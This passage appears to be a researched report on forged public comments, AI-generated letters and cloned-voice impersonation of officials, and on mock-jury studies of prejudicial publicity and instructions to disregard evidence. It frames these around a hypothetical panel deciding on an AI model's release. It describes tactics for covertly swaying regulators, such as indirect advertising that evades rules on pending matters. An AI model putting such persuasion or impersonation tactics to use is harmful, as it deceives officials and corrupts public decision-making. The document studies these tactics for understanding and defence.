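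The fake comments supported both sides of the dispute. According to the Longterm Wiki summary of her report, broadband companies secretly spent $8.2 million on a campaign that produced about 9 million of them. A single college student submitted 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, using automated software and invented identities. The companies' campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect the details of people who have supposedly given consent. In 2023 three of those firms agreed to pay $615,000, less than a tenth of the campaign's cost. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) points out that the attorney general's announcement did not name any of the broadband companies.

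The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal. Its chairman had announced the plan before most of the comments came in, so there is little reason to think the forgeries decided the vote. They did make the docket nearly useless as a guide to public opinion, and they buried the comments of several million real people.

Many of the forgeries were recognizable by their wording. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million comments built from one template by swapping in synonyms. They repeated the same sentence structures, a clue that generative AI would have removed.

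### Two tests on real officials

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, singles out letters to elected officials and online comments to agencies as vulnerable to AI. Both are ways of learning what the public wants, and researchers had already tested both with models that are now very old.

In October 2019, a federal agency was taking public comments online about Idaho's proposal to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. To test the comment system, Harvard student Max Weiss adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write comments about the proposal. A program submitted 1,001 of them over four days, and the website accepted them all. He stopped when they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments in the docket. When he asked people to sort a sample of real and machine-written comments, they did no better than chance. He then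 told the agency and withdrew his submissions.

This shows that one student could submit most of the comments in a small docket. Weiss withdrew the comments to avoid affecting the decision, so it doesn't show whether they would have changed it. The people who sorted the comments were survey participants, not agency staff, who read comments for a living and might have noticed something the participants missed.

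In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators in an experiment they published in 2023. People wrote some of the emails, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the others. The emails covered six issues, including gun control and policing, and argued from the left or the right. The researchers randomly assigned which emails each legislator received and counted the replies. They reasoned that a legislator's office would be less likely to answer an email if it suspected that a machine had written it.

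Legislators and their staff replied to human and AI letters at statistically indistinguishable rates on three of the six issues. On the other three, the reply rate for AI letters was lower by about two percentage points on average.

A reply does not show that a legislator's vote would change. Legislative offices answer mail from people they disagree with, often with a standard letter, and an assistant may do it without the legislator ever seeing the original. Kreps and Kriner's results therefore measure whether AI-written mail can get past the first reader. The experiment is still unusual because its participants were real officials going about their work, and Kreps and Kriner did not need permission to write to them.

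### Profiles and cloned voices

The campaigns described so far sent large numbers of messages to whole boards and legislatures. The investor in the earlier example instead wanted a different approach to each of five people. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, suggest that someone has at least prepared to tailor persuasion to individuals in this way.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained the GoLaxy documents and published their findings in August 2025. According to the documents, GoLaxy had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents also describe an AI system that tracks public debate, works out what particular people believe, and uses realistic fake accounts to send them tailored messages. The researchers connected the company's work to influence campaigns in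 Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied this and said that it had not specially collected data on American officials.

The published findings contain no evidence that the company sent a tailored message to a member of Congress. It is also unclear whether such profiles would make messages more persuasive, because personalisation added little in the *Levers* experiments.

Impersonators have gone further and contacted their targets. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked politically charged questions, including whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

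In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior American officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April, many of them to current and former officials. Around the same time, senators, governors and business executives heard from someone pretending to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some heard a voice that resembled hers. The impostor asked one member of Congress for a list of people whom the President might pardon.

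That June, an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the impostor was probably trying to get information or access to accounts. An American official described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. In December 2025 the FBI reported that such impersonations dated back to 2023 and were continuing.

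Most of these callers seem to have wanted passwords, money or information, so they are closer to fraudsters than to lobbyists. The pardon request was closer to official business, and Cardin's caller may have hoped to extract an embarrassing statement. But a caller who can use a fake voice to persuade a governor to open a link could also use one to urge a commissioner to delay a vote. The commissioner might have less reason for suspicion than the targets who are known to have resisted, because a short call from a former colleague about a case they have both been following seems less unusual than a strange request from a cabinet member.

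### Campaigns over decisions about AI

Few documented campaigns of this kind concern a decision about AI itself. The closest case is a dispute over Project Jupiter, a large data centre for Oracle and OpenAI that developers plan to build in southern New Mexico. The developers need an air quality permit from the state's environment department for the gas-powered fuel cells that would supply its electricity. The department has to judge emissions, not the safety of any AI model, but its decision affects how much computing power an AI company will have.

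The dispute began in June 2026, when New Mexico residents found letters supporting Project Jupiter under their names on the state's comment website. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) reports that canvassers for the project had approached people in at least three cities. Several elected officials then said that their names had been used too. In July, the state's Department of Justice opened an investigation of the developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, according to Lopez's *New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments on Project Jupiter* (2026).

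New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had his office analyse the whole Project Jupiter docket instead of writing to a sample of senders. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports that between 10,000 and 10,600 of the 17,419 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. These comments came from about 9,000 internet addresses, and most listed out-of-state phone numbers. About 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from 17 internet addresses. Another 22 comments, bearing the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, all came from one computer.

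Thousands of people each sending the same letter is typical of an ordinary mass comment campaign, although the out-of-state phone numbers need explaining. Thousands of comments from 17 addresses could be forgeries or submissions by an advocacy group for its members. The 22 comments are the clearest sign of deception, because several of the officials told Torrez that they had not written or authorised them. Torrez wrote that his findings did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what anyone intended. He did not report any use of AI.

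He asked the environment department to mark the suspect comments as unverified and set them aside, and to have the hearing officer rule on whether they should count towards "significant public interest" in the permit. He also advised the department to consider reopening the comment period if nobody could verify the records. The department learned of the problem before it decided, unlike the air board in Los Angeles.

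## How much does prejudicial information change jury verdicts?

Mock-jury experiments have the control group that those campaigns lacked. On average, prejudicial news raises the share of guilty votes by about 16 percentage points when the case could go either way, though results vary widely between studies.

### From a correlation to conviction rates

The best-known estimate comes from Nancy Steblay and colleagues, who in 1999 combined 44 tests involving a total of 5,755 participants. Researchers usually give the average effect as a correlation of 0.16, where 0 would mean that publicity had no relation to verdicts and 1 would mean that it determined every verdict. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2021) cited the estimate to the U.S. Supreme Court in support of the Boston Marathon bomber's side in a dispute over jury selection.

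Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe (2011) later drew on 99 studies and found almost the same figure, 0.163, for judgments people made after seeing the trial evidence, and an average of 0.323 for judgments made before seeing it. The trial therefore seems to remove about half of the effect, though the two averages come from partly different sets of studies.

If half of 200 mock jurors read hostile news about the defendant, the other half read something neutral, and 100 of the 200 vote guilty, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that 58% of those who read the hostile news convict, compared with 42% of the others. When the two groups are the same size, the gap between their conviction rates is 2r√(p(1−p)), where r is the correlation and p is the overall share of guilty votes. Here p is 0.5, so the gap equals r, or 16 percentage points.

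The conversion assumes that half of all participants convict. If the evidence is so weak that only 10% do, the same correlation means conviction rates of about 15% and 5% in the two groups. The conversion also assumes yes-or-no verdicts. Many studies instead ask people to rate guilt on a scale, so their percentages are only approximate.

The five-member panel in the earlier example needs three votes to release the AI model. If each member independently has a 42% chance of voting yes, the panel votes for release 35% of the time. If each member's chance rises to 58%, it does so 65% of the time. Real members talk to one another and may not respond as mock jurors do, but when a body decides by majority, a modest change in how likely each member is to vote yes can considerably change the likely outcome.

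The effect also varies widely around the average. Locatelli and colleagues calculated that the true effect in any one study could plausibly lie between −0.22 and 0.55, so some studies should find a large effect, some none and a few the reverse. The strength of the evidence explains part of this variation. Locatelli and colleagues found the largest effects in cases of moderate strength, and Devine and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in real Indiana trials, where publicity was related to the verdict only when the evidence was neither weak nor strong. The evidence in decisions about releasing an AI model will often be of moderate strength too, at least when the decisions are controversial.

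Publicity can also help a defendant. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a Purdue University thesis that combined 98 effects, found that favourable coverage lowered perceptions of guilt and hostile coverage raised them. The size of the effect depended on factors including the crime, the medium and the delay. It also depended on whether the study had been published, which is a reason to be wary of averages drawn mainly from journals.

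### How a news story gets into a verdict

Psychologists have proposed several ways that prejudicial information could affect verdicts, and more than one can operate in the same juror. The simplest is that it gives jurors an early impression of the people involved. Otto, Penrod and Dexter (1994) gave participants different pieces of information about a defendant and then showed them a videotaped trial. People who learned of a criminal record, which proved nothing about the charge, were more likely to see the defendant as a typical criminal, and this in turn led to more guilty verdicts.

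A second route is predecisional distortion, the tendency to interpret new evidence as supporting whichever side one already favours. Suppose a news story makes a juror lean slightly towards the prosecution. She then hears an ambiguous first witness as helpful to the prosecution, leans further that way, and hears the next witness with that stronger leaning. By the end she may believe that the testimony alone convinced her.

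Bakhshay and colleagues describe several experiments that support this account. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that potential jurors bent testimony towards the side they currently favoured. When Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004) added publicity, people who had seen hostile news were more likely than a control group to think the prosecution was leading during the trial. Ruva and LeVasseur (2012) studied 30 mock-jury deliberations. Jurors who had read hostile publicity more often discussed ambiguous evidence in a way that supported the prosecution, and they rarely interpreted new evidence in the defendant's favour.

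Palo Alto University describes another jury experiment, in which participants' interpretation of the evidence and their view of the defendant's credibility statistically accounted for the effect of publicity on guilt ratings. This result is consistent with both routes but can't prove either, because the researchers did not assign participants' impressions or interpretations.

Emotion matters too. Dumas and colleagues (2014) had more than 300 people read press articles about a criminal trial in France. Some articles said only that the defendants had committed the crime, while others told the story of the crime, often graphically. Both kinds increased judgments of guilt, but the stories also aroused anger and were associated with higher rates of guilty judgments. The participants based their judgments on the articles, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the anger would last through a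 trial.

Honess, Charman and Levi (2003) interviewed 50 people who had lived through long and heavy coverage of a British fraud case, then showed them a six-hour re-enactment of the trial over several days. Those who remembered the coverage in emotional terms, such as "ruthless con-artists", were more likely to convict, while those who remembered only facts were not. The researchers did not control what people remembered, so those who were hostile to the defendants from the start may simply have remembered the insults better.

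The last route is a memory error. A juror can remember a fact but forget where she learned it, and so mistake a newspaper's claim for testimony. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007) compared jurors who had read about a case with jurors who had read unrelated news. After deliberating, those who had read about the case were more likely to remember information from the articles as trial evidence. Trying hard to use only the evidence does little to prevent this error, because the juror believes a witness gave her the fact. After 60 days of reading, a commissioner could likewise remember a claim from the investor's letter as a finding in the technical file.

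### When publicity attacks the prosecution

Most of this research concerns publicity that hurts the defendant. Ruva and Coy (2020) also tested publicity that helps the defendant, in an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*. They used the real case of a babysitter accused of killing a nine-month-old boy. The 495 student participants first read either news about the case or unrelated crime stories. A week later they watched a 21-minute edit of the trial footage, gave a private verdict, and deliberated for up to 25 minutes in 96 juries of four to six people.

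One set of articles reported that another child had died in the babysitter's care. The other set attacked the prosecution's case by describing the parents' criminal past and their lack of concern about the boy's injuries. Before deliberation, the first set moved individual verdicts toward guilty, and the second moved them toward not guilty.

The jury verdicts were less symmetrical. According to the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*, all 16 juries made up entirely of people who had read the anti-prosecution articles acquitted. Of the juries made up entirely of people who had read the articles against the babysitter, 38% convicted. Only the first group's verdicts showed a clear sign of bias. On juries where about half the members had read the anti-prosecution articles and the rest had read nothing about the case, 81% acquitted, and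 the readers' doubts appear to have spread to the others.

One trial is too little evidence for the university's conclusion that media coverage is more likely to produce acquittals than convictions. The two sets of articles differed in content as well as direction, because those about the parents suggested another possible killer, while those about the babysitter only made her look worse. A prosecutor also has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so an article can lead to an acquittal without persuading anyone that the babysitter is innocent.

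If the same holds outside criminal courts, the side that doesn't have to prove its case would have the advantage. A competitor could block the release of an AI model by raising doubts about the tests if the company must show that the model is safe. If the agency must instead show that the model is dangerous, the investor could raise doubts about the agency's evidence.

### Real publicity about a real trial

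In 2006, undercover New York police officers fired 50 shots at a car and killed Sean Bell on the night before his wedding. Three officers faced trial after heavy coverage, some of it supporting each side. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, with two colleagues, followed the trial using a shadow jury, a group of people who judge a real case as it happens but have no power over its outcome (*Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, 2014).

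The researchers recruited 115 New Yorkers, 85% of whom already knew of the case, and 156 people in Boston, 5% of whom did. Over ten weeks, participants went online six times, for about half an hour each time, to read or watch new material from the trial. The researchers attended court every day to prepare this material. The New Yorkers had seen whatever coverage they happened to see in the 14 months since the shooting. The Bostonians read five or ten real newspaper articles, slanted towards one side, two weeks before the trial.

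| Participants | Slant towards the prosecution | Slant towards the defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, ordinary exposure to the news | 72.4% found the officers guilty of something | 40.6% | 32 pp |
| Boston, articles supplied by the researchers | 62.8% | 40% | 23 pp |

These gaps are bigger than the 16 points in the worked example partly because they come from comparing publicity with opposite slants, which is a larger contrast than publicity against no publicity.

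The New York result is more realistic than the Boston one but harder to interpret. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who commented on the study, noted that sceptics could say it merely shows that biased people stayed biased. Someone who distrusts the police may seek out coverage that agrees with her, and would perhaps have convicted without it. The Boston result largely answers this objection, because the researchers chose the slant of the articles that people read.

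Daftary-Kapur and Penrod found no significant difference between the two cities and took this as support for laboratory research. The support is real but imprecise. With samples of this size, the true gaps in New York and Boston could differ by 20 points and the study might easily miss it. (The real officers chose to be tried by a judge instead of a jury, and he acquitted them.)

### Companies, lawsuits and advertising

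The investor's panel will judge a company's product, so civil lawsuits are a closer comparison than murder trials. In *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002) gave 72 students a one-page summary of a woman's suit against a chemical company. She claimed that a substance leaking from the company's dump had caused her cancer, and the experts disagreed about whether it could. Before reading the summary, each student read one of three short articles.

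Of the students who read a neutral article, 46% found the company liable. The share rose to 75% when the article mentioned earlier lawsuits and a Greenpeace report that the company was covering up pollution. It fell to 25% when the article said that the woman had a record of fraud and rarely drank tap water. The drop was not quite statistically significant, as there were only 24 students in each group. The articles did not detectably change how much money students awarded, but only the 35 who found the company liable could award any.

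The students read the article, the case and the questions in one sitting, a weakness of many such experiments. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. The 50-point gap between the two slanted articles is therefore probably larger than a real newspaper would produce.

In all these experiments, the prejudicial material concerned the case itself. American insurance companies took a less direct approach in the 1970s, buying advertisements that told the public large jury awards were driving up everyone's premiums. This is the closest jury parallel to a paid persuasion campaign, since the sponsors had money at stake and the readers included future jurors. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested the advertisements' effect in *Insurance Advertising and Jury Awards* (1979). People who had read one of them awarded an injured plaintiff less for pain and suffering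 than people who had not.

One short experiment is weak evidence for the power of an advertising campaign, and later work has mostly taken a different approach. *Jurors' Attitudes About Civil Litigation and the Size of Damage Awards* (Greene, Goodman and Loftus, 1991) examined the attitudes jurors already hold. A link between those attitudes and the size of awards would not by itself show that advertisements had created the attitudes.

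Greene and Loftus (1984) found better support for Loftus's idea by accident. They were studying eyewitness testimony when their mock jurors suddenly began to convict less often. Many said they had been thinking of a man named Titus, who had recently been released after his accuser turned out to have identified the wrong person. His case was unrelated to the one they were judging. In a second study, people who had heard of a mistaken identification in another case were also less likely to convict.

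A sponsor could use this to get around rules that cover only communications about a pending matter. The investor might pay for a year of accurate articles about regulators who delayed useful technologies, without any article mentioning the AI model or the panel.

### The dispute over realism

Judges have often declined to rely on this research. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod report that in 1996 the judge in the Oklahoma City bombing case trusted his own experience as a trial lawyer and judge more than he trusted studies "consisting of largely simulated trials". He still moved the trial to another state. Some psychologists and communication scholars share his doubts about such studies.

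The best-known criticism of jury simulations, that they use students as jurors, is perhaps the least damaging. Bornstein (1999) reviewed two decades of simulations in a leading journal and found that 65% had used undergraduates, but that students and other adults seldom behaved very differently. Locatelli and colleagues also found no reliable difference. In the analysis by Steblay and colleagues, effects were larger among people eligible for jury service than among students.

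Short written cases are a more serious problem. More than half of the simulations Bornstein reviewed presented the trial in writing, and Locatelli and colleagues found smaller effects when the presentation was more realistic. A one-page summary gives people little to think about except the article they have just read, whereas a real trial may last weeks.

Jon Bruschke, the best-known sceptic, argues mainly that jurors forget pretrial publicity. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he recalls a study in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one person could remember the name. Real defendants usually wait six months to two years for a trial, while experiments rarely wait more than a few weeks. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), for example, the delay averaged nine days, and publicity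 still raised convictions among the 330 students.

However, people can forget a name and still keep the impression they formed. The New Yorkers in the shadow jury saw the first coverage 14 months before the trial, and its slant still matched their verdicts. But newspapers kept writing about the case, which could have refreshed their memories.

Bruschke and William Loges also examined real federal murder trials over three years and found equal conviction rates in cases with heavy publicity and cases with none. Cases with a little publicity had the highest rate. Among defendants who were convicted, those whose cases had more publicity tended to get longer sentences.

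The comparison uses real verdicts, which no experiment can offer, but it isn't a fair test of publicity. Coverage wasn't assigned at random, and the researchers counted articles without recording whether they were hostile. Heavily covered defendants may also differ from others in ways that help them. Bruschke himself suggests that publicity can bring a defendant more resources, and a better lawyer could offset a jury's bias so that it doesn't show in the statistics. Devine and colleagues, who did account for the strength of the evidence, found a relation between publicity and verdicts, though they relied on judges to say whether the publicity had been significant.

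The sceptics Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues add in *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects* (2016) that earlier studies divide about equally into those that found an effect, those that found none and those with mixed results. This split is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds. The 44 tests in the 1999 analysis had an average of 131 participants. If publicity raised the conviction rate from 42% to 58%, a test of that size would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. Many studies would therefore miss a real effect of moderate size.

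The hardest objection to answer is that the jurors in these studies faced no real stakes. Padawer-Singer and Barton (1975) made their study more realistic than most by working with a New York court, drawing people from its jury pool and seating them in a courtroom in groups of twelve. Juries that had read of a confession and a criminal record were more likely to convict. But those jurors, like the shadow jurors forty years later, knew that nobody would go to prison. Real responsibility might make people more careful, but it would not necessarily help them notice that they had distorted a piece of evidence or misremembered its source.

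Bruschke's point about forgetting also applies less to a persuasion campaign than to newspaper coverage of a crime, which usually peaks around the arrest, long before a jury hears the case. The investor can send the last letter the day before the panel votes.

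## Does an instruction to disregard information work?

Suppose the investor's last letter reaches the panel the day before the vote, and that evening the staff discover that it is a forgery. The easiest remedy is for the chair to tell the other members to ignore it, as a judge does when a witness mentions something the rules forbid. Psychologists have tested the judge's instruction many times. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that the instruction does not eliminate the effect of inadmissible evidence on verdicts, though jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason.

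*Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, by the law professor David Sklansky, quotes findings from a comparison of studies. Evidence that jurors were told to disregard still had a small but robust effect, whether it favoured the prosecution or the defence. Prosecution evidence kept more of its influence when the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said that it came from an illegal source. It kept less when the judge called it unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant, or added a general reminder at the end of the trial. The studies also differed in other ways, so these patterns are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the reason.

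Steblay and colleagues found that evidence gained weight when a lawyer contested it and the judge admitted it. A panel member who unsuccessfully challenges a letter could therefore make it more influential than if she had said nothing.

American courts mostly assume that jurors follow an instruction to disregard information. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a lesson for trial lawyers, calls this presumption an article of faith in the law. But judges sometimes assume the opposite. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes the appeal of John Poole, whom a Michigan court sentenced to life in prison when he was eighteen. His lawyer had not objected to inadmissible hearsay. The appeals court excused this, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the remark would likely have drawn the jury's attention to it.

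### Why jurors may not comply

In his 1994 theory of ironic mental control, Daniel Wegner argued that people who try not to think of something have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. Pushing the thought away takes effort, while the checking is nearly automatic. When people are tired or busy, they become worse at pushing the thought away but keep checking for it, which makes it more prominent. An instruction to disregard information should therefore do the most harm to jurors who are already struggling to follow a complicated trial.

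Reactance is closer to resentment. People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom want to restore it, so a juror may pay more attention to a fact because the judge has forbidden her to use it. If reactance is why instructions fail, a stern instruction should be less effective than a mild one, even when the juror is rested and has only one thing to ignore.

Both theories predict that an instruction to disregard information can be worse than no instruction, and sometimes it has been. In the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, some mock jurors heard that a defendant had insurance. Those whom the judge told to disregard this awarded more money than those who heard it without objection. In a 1977 experiment by Wolf and Montgomery, jurors ignored a police officer's inadmissible testimony only if the judge did not admonish them to do so. But Sklansky points out that the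 objection in that experiment was bizarre, because it claimed that a stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had seen. Jurors who ignored a ruling like that may have been puzzled rather than resentful.

Jurors may also be able to ignore the evidence but not want to. In *Intentionally "Biased"*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn used standard experiments on information that participants are supposed to ignore, and asked people whether they wanted to use it. Most said they did. In another of their studies, the information affected only the people who wanted to use it. This fits the just verdict hypothesis, which Hougham (2011) explains in *Judicial Instructions and the Juror’s Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. According to this hypothesis, jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so they use whatever seems relevant and reliable, including evidence that a judge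 has excluded on a legal technicality.

These accounts suggest different remedies. A chair worried about ironic control would keep the instruction short and give it while members are fresh, and a chair worried about reactance would ask politely. If members use the letter because they want to get the decision right, neither remedy will help much, and they need to hear why using it would make the decision worse.

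Even a juror who is willing to disregard testimony may be unable to undo its effects. Because of predecisional distortion, the testimony may already have shaped how she understood other witnesses, and excluding it doesn't automatically remove those interpretations. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their view of the case throughout a trial as new evidence comes in, so they should be able to drop evidence as well as add it. That seems right for evidence they can easily identify, but less so for an impression whose origin they have forgotten.

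### Reasons that help and reasons that backfire

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested the just verdict idea in 1997 with 81 mock jurors and a wiretap that incriminated the defendant. Jurors largely disregarded the wiretap when the judge excluded it as unreliable, but they convicted more often when he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. Both groups heard the same evidence and the same instruction to ignore the wiretap. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so a juror who wants to reach the correct verdict has a reason to keep using it. The experiment may exaggerate the difference because it spread so few participants over several conditions, but Steblay and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they compared reasons for exclusion.

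Explaining the law behind an instruction to disregard evidence can also make jurors less likely to follow it. In a 1995 study by Kerri Pickel, summarised by Sklansky, students listened to a recorded theft trial. They followed an instruction to disregard hearsay whether or not the judge explained the law, but followed an instruction to disregard a prior conviction only if the judge gave no explanation. Pickel suspected that the students viewed the fairness of using the two kinds of evidence differently. Explaining why the law forbids using a criminal record may only remind jurors that they think the record is relevant.

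But a fuller explanation can also help, even when the reason is illegality. Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* describes a mock trial in which Dietvorst and Simonsohn told participants that a piece of evidence was inadmissible because someone had obtained it illegally. Participants were more likely to ignore it when they learned the reasoning behind the rule, and the more detailed the explanation, the more they complied. The studies used different cases and evidence, so it's hard to say why the explanation helped here and hurt in Pickel's. An explanation may work when it changes people's minds about whether they should use the evidence, and fail when it only cites a rule they disagree with.

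In 1997, Steven Fein and two colleagues gave jurors a reason to distrust whoever had introduced the information. In one experiment, some jurors read a newspaper article in which the defence attorney questioned the press's motives for printing incriminating claims. In another, the defence attorney objected to testimony and asked why the prosecutor had brought it up. According to Sandberg and colleagues, jurors made suspicious in these ways reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard the information. *Hype and Suspicion* (Fein et al., 1997) also found that publicity read a few days before the trial moved people towards a guilty verdict unless the coverage itself gave them grounds for suspicion.

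These are the most encouraging results for any remedy applied after exposure, but the remedy has two limits. A judge has to look impartial, so a lawyer would have to raise the suspicion. And doubting someone's motives doesn't establish whether their information is true. The investor in the earlier example has a selfish motive for sending test results to the panel, but the tests may still be sound.

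Whether people can disregard information also depends on how memorable it is. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that jurors could ignore inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. Decision-makers may therefore find a campaign's most vivid story the hardest part to set aside.

### Four remedies at once

Sandberg and colleagues combined the most promising ideas. Their mock jurors read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and learned of an old conviction that the rules excluded. The researchers tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

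- Suspicion: the defence attorney suggested that the prosecution had raised the old conviction because its case was weak.
- A substantive reason: the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than new ones.
- Commitment: jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Advice: jurors suggested how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

The last two came from research on sales. People who have made a commitment tend to stick to it even when the terms change, and customers are more willing to buy from a company that asks for their advice.

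In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 322 people to the 16 combinations of the four additions. None worked on its own. The substantive reason was associated with slightly fewer acquittals, though this could easily be chance. The only significant result was the interaction of all four (p = 0.03), and the researchers estimated that using all four together raised acquittals from 48% to 60%.

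That result is weaker than it looks. The study tested 15 effects without correcting for their number, and if none of them were real, the chance that at least one would reach the usual significance threshold is about 54%. In this kind of analysis, the interaction also compares people who got an even number of additions (none, two or four) with people who got one or three, not the full package with no additions. Each combination had only about 20 people, far too few to make that direct comparison.

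The second study, a better test, assigned 624 new participants to four groups. The conviction rate was 43.5% among people who never learned of the old conviction, 44.7% among those who learned of it without any objection, 46.5% among those who also got the judge's instruction, and 37.2% among those who got the instruction and the whole package. The differences among the groups were not significant in an overall test (p = 0.37).

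The package beat the plain instruction on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but the more usual two-tailed test gives p = 0.098. The researchers also describe people who got the plain instruction as 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

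Hearing about the old conviction raised the conviction rate by only 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so there was no clear bias for the package to remove. People who received the package convicted less often than people who never heard about the old conviction. That could be chance, or the package may have made jurors more doubtful about the prosecution in general. Sandberg and colleagues could have checked for this with a group that got the package without hearing about the old conviction, but they had no such group. They also had no attention checks, and participants spent an average of about eight minutes on the task.

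General education about bias has done no better. A federal court in Washington state developed a video to reduce jurors' implicit biases, and *Trial by Tabloid* tested whether it would also reduce the effect of pretrial publicity. Some of the student participants watched the video before the trial, but it did not reduce the effect. The video wasn't designed for this, and the researchers suggest a more tailored remedy may be needed.

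### When the evidence is stronger

The old conviction had too little effect to test whether an instruction can remove a large bias. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2026) faced the same problem at first in *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* In experiments with 1,432 Americans, participants listened to about five minutes of evidence that an employee had stolen $5,200 from his employer's safe. The researchers tried five versions of a bad record, including a previous theft at the same premises, and none increased guilty verdicts. They got around the problem by using an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted taking the money.

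Hearing the wiretap raised the share of people who chose to convict from about 56% to 94%, as implied by the odds that Engel and colleagues report. A plain instruction to disregard it lowered the figure to about 82%. Telling people that ignoring such information is hard, and asking them to make an effort, lowered it to about 75%. Offering 50 cents to anyone whose verdict matched the majority verdict of people who had not heard the wiretap had the same effect, but no court could do this. Explaining that the recording violated the defendant's constitutional rights worked no better than the plain instruction, as the just verdict hypothesis would predict.

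| Share voting guilty | Old conviction (Sandberg and colleagues) | Wiretapped admission (Engel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard the evidence | 43.5% | 56% |
| Heard it, no instruction | 44.7% | 94% |
| Heard it, plain instruction | 46.5% | 82% |
| Heard it, added help | 37.2% (four-part package) | 75% (told it is hard and asked to make an effort) |

In the right-hand column, the plain instruction removed about a third of the wiretap's effect (about 12 of 38 points), and the request for effort removed about half. With 88 people in each instruction group, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the groups at different times, so not every comparison in the column is between randomly assigned groups. Still, all four instructions significantly reduced convictions, though people given any of them convicted significantly more often than people who never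 heard the wiretap.

Engel and colleagues gave the same kinds of instructions to people who had heard about a prior conviction, which had not biased them. After the request for effort, about 40% convicted, compared with 56% of people who had never heard of the conviction. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but it resembles the undershoot in the package experiment. Freedman and colleagues found something similar in 1998. Publicity alone had no effect on convictions, but publicity plus an admonition slightly lowered them. People told to correct for a bias may do so even when they don't have one.

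### Do imperfect instructions still help?

Sklansky argues that lawyers and psychologists have judged instructions to disregard evidence too harshly. He says judges ask jurors only to disregard the evidence, not to forget it, which nobody can do on command. People disregard facts whenever they apply a rule that makes some of them irrelevant. He adds that an instruction can be worth giving even if it works imperfectly, since everything else about a jury trial is imperfect too.

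Sklansky also thinks that many of the experiments were unfair tests. Some compared jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill, which can show that the drug isn't a complete cure, but not whether it does any good. In other experiments, the instructions made little sense, or researchers treated the lack of a significant difference as proof that the instruction had done nothing. Most of the experiments asked individuals for a verdict without letting them deliberate.

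Sklansky lists 33 published studies. The instruction worked in some, failed in others and backfired in several. He also shows that later writers misreported one of the successes, a London School of Economics experiment published in 1973 in which an instruction eliminated the effect of a prior conviction. Some wrote that it had only slightly reduced the effect, and others that it had done nothing. Sklansky suspects that psychologists wanted to prove the courts wrong and preferred results that did so, but a few misreadings are weak evidence of bias across the field.

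The wiretap experiment is a good test of his view because it makes the comparison he wanted, between people who heard the evidence with an instruction and people who heard it without one. It supports his main point, since even the plain instruction removed a substantial part of the evidence's effect. The package experiment doesn't count against his view, because neither the evidence nor the plain instruction made a detectable difference. Sandberg and colleagues therefore had little basis for concluding that such instructions had failed again.

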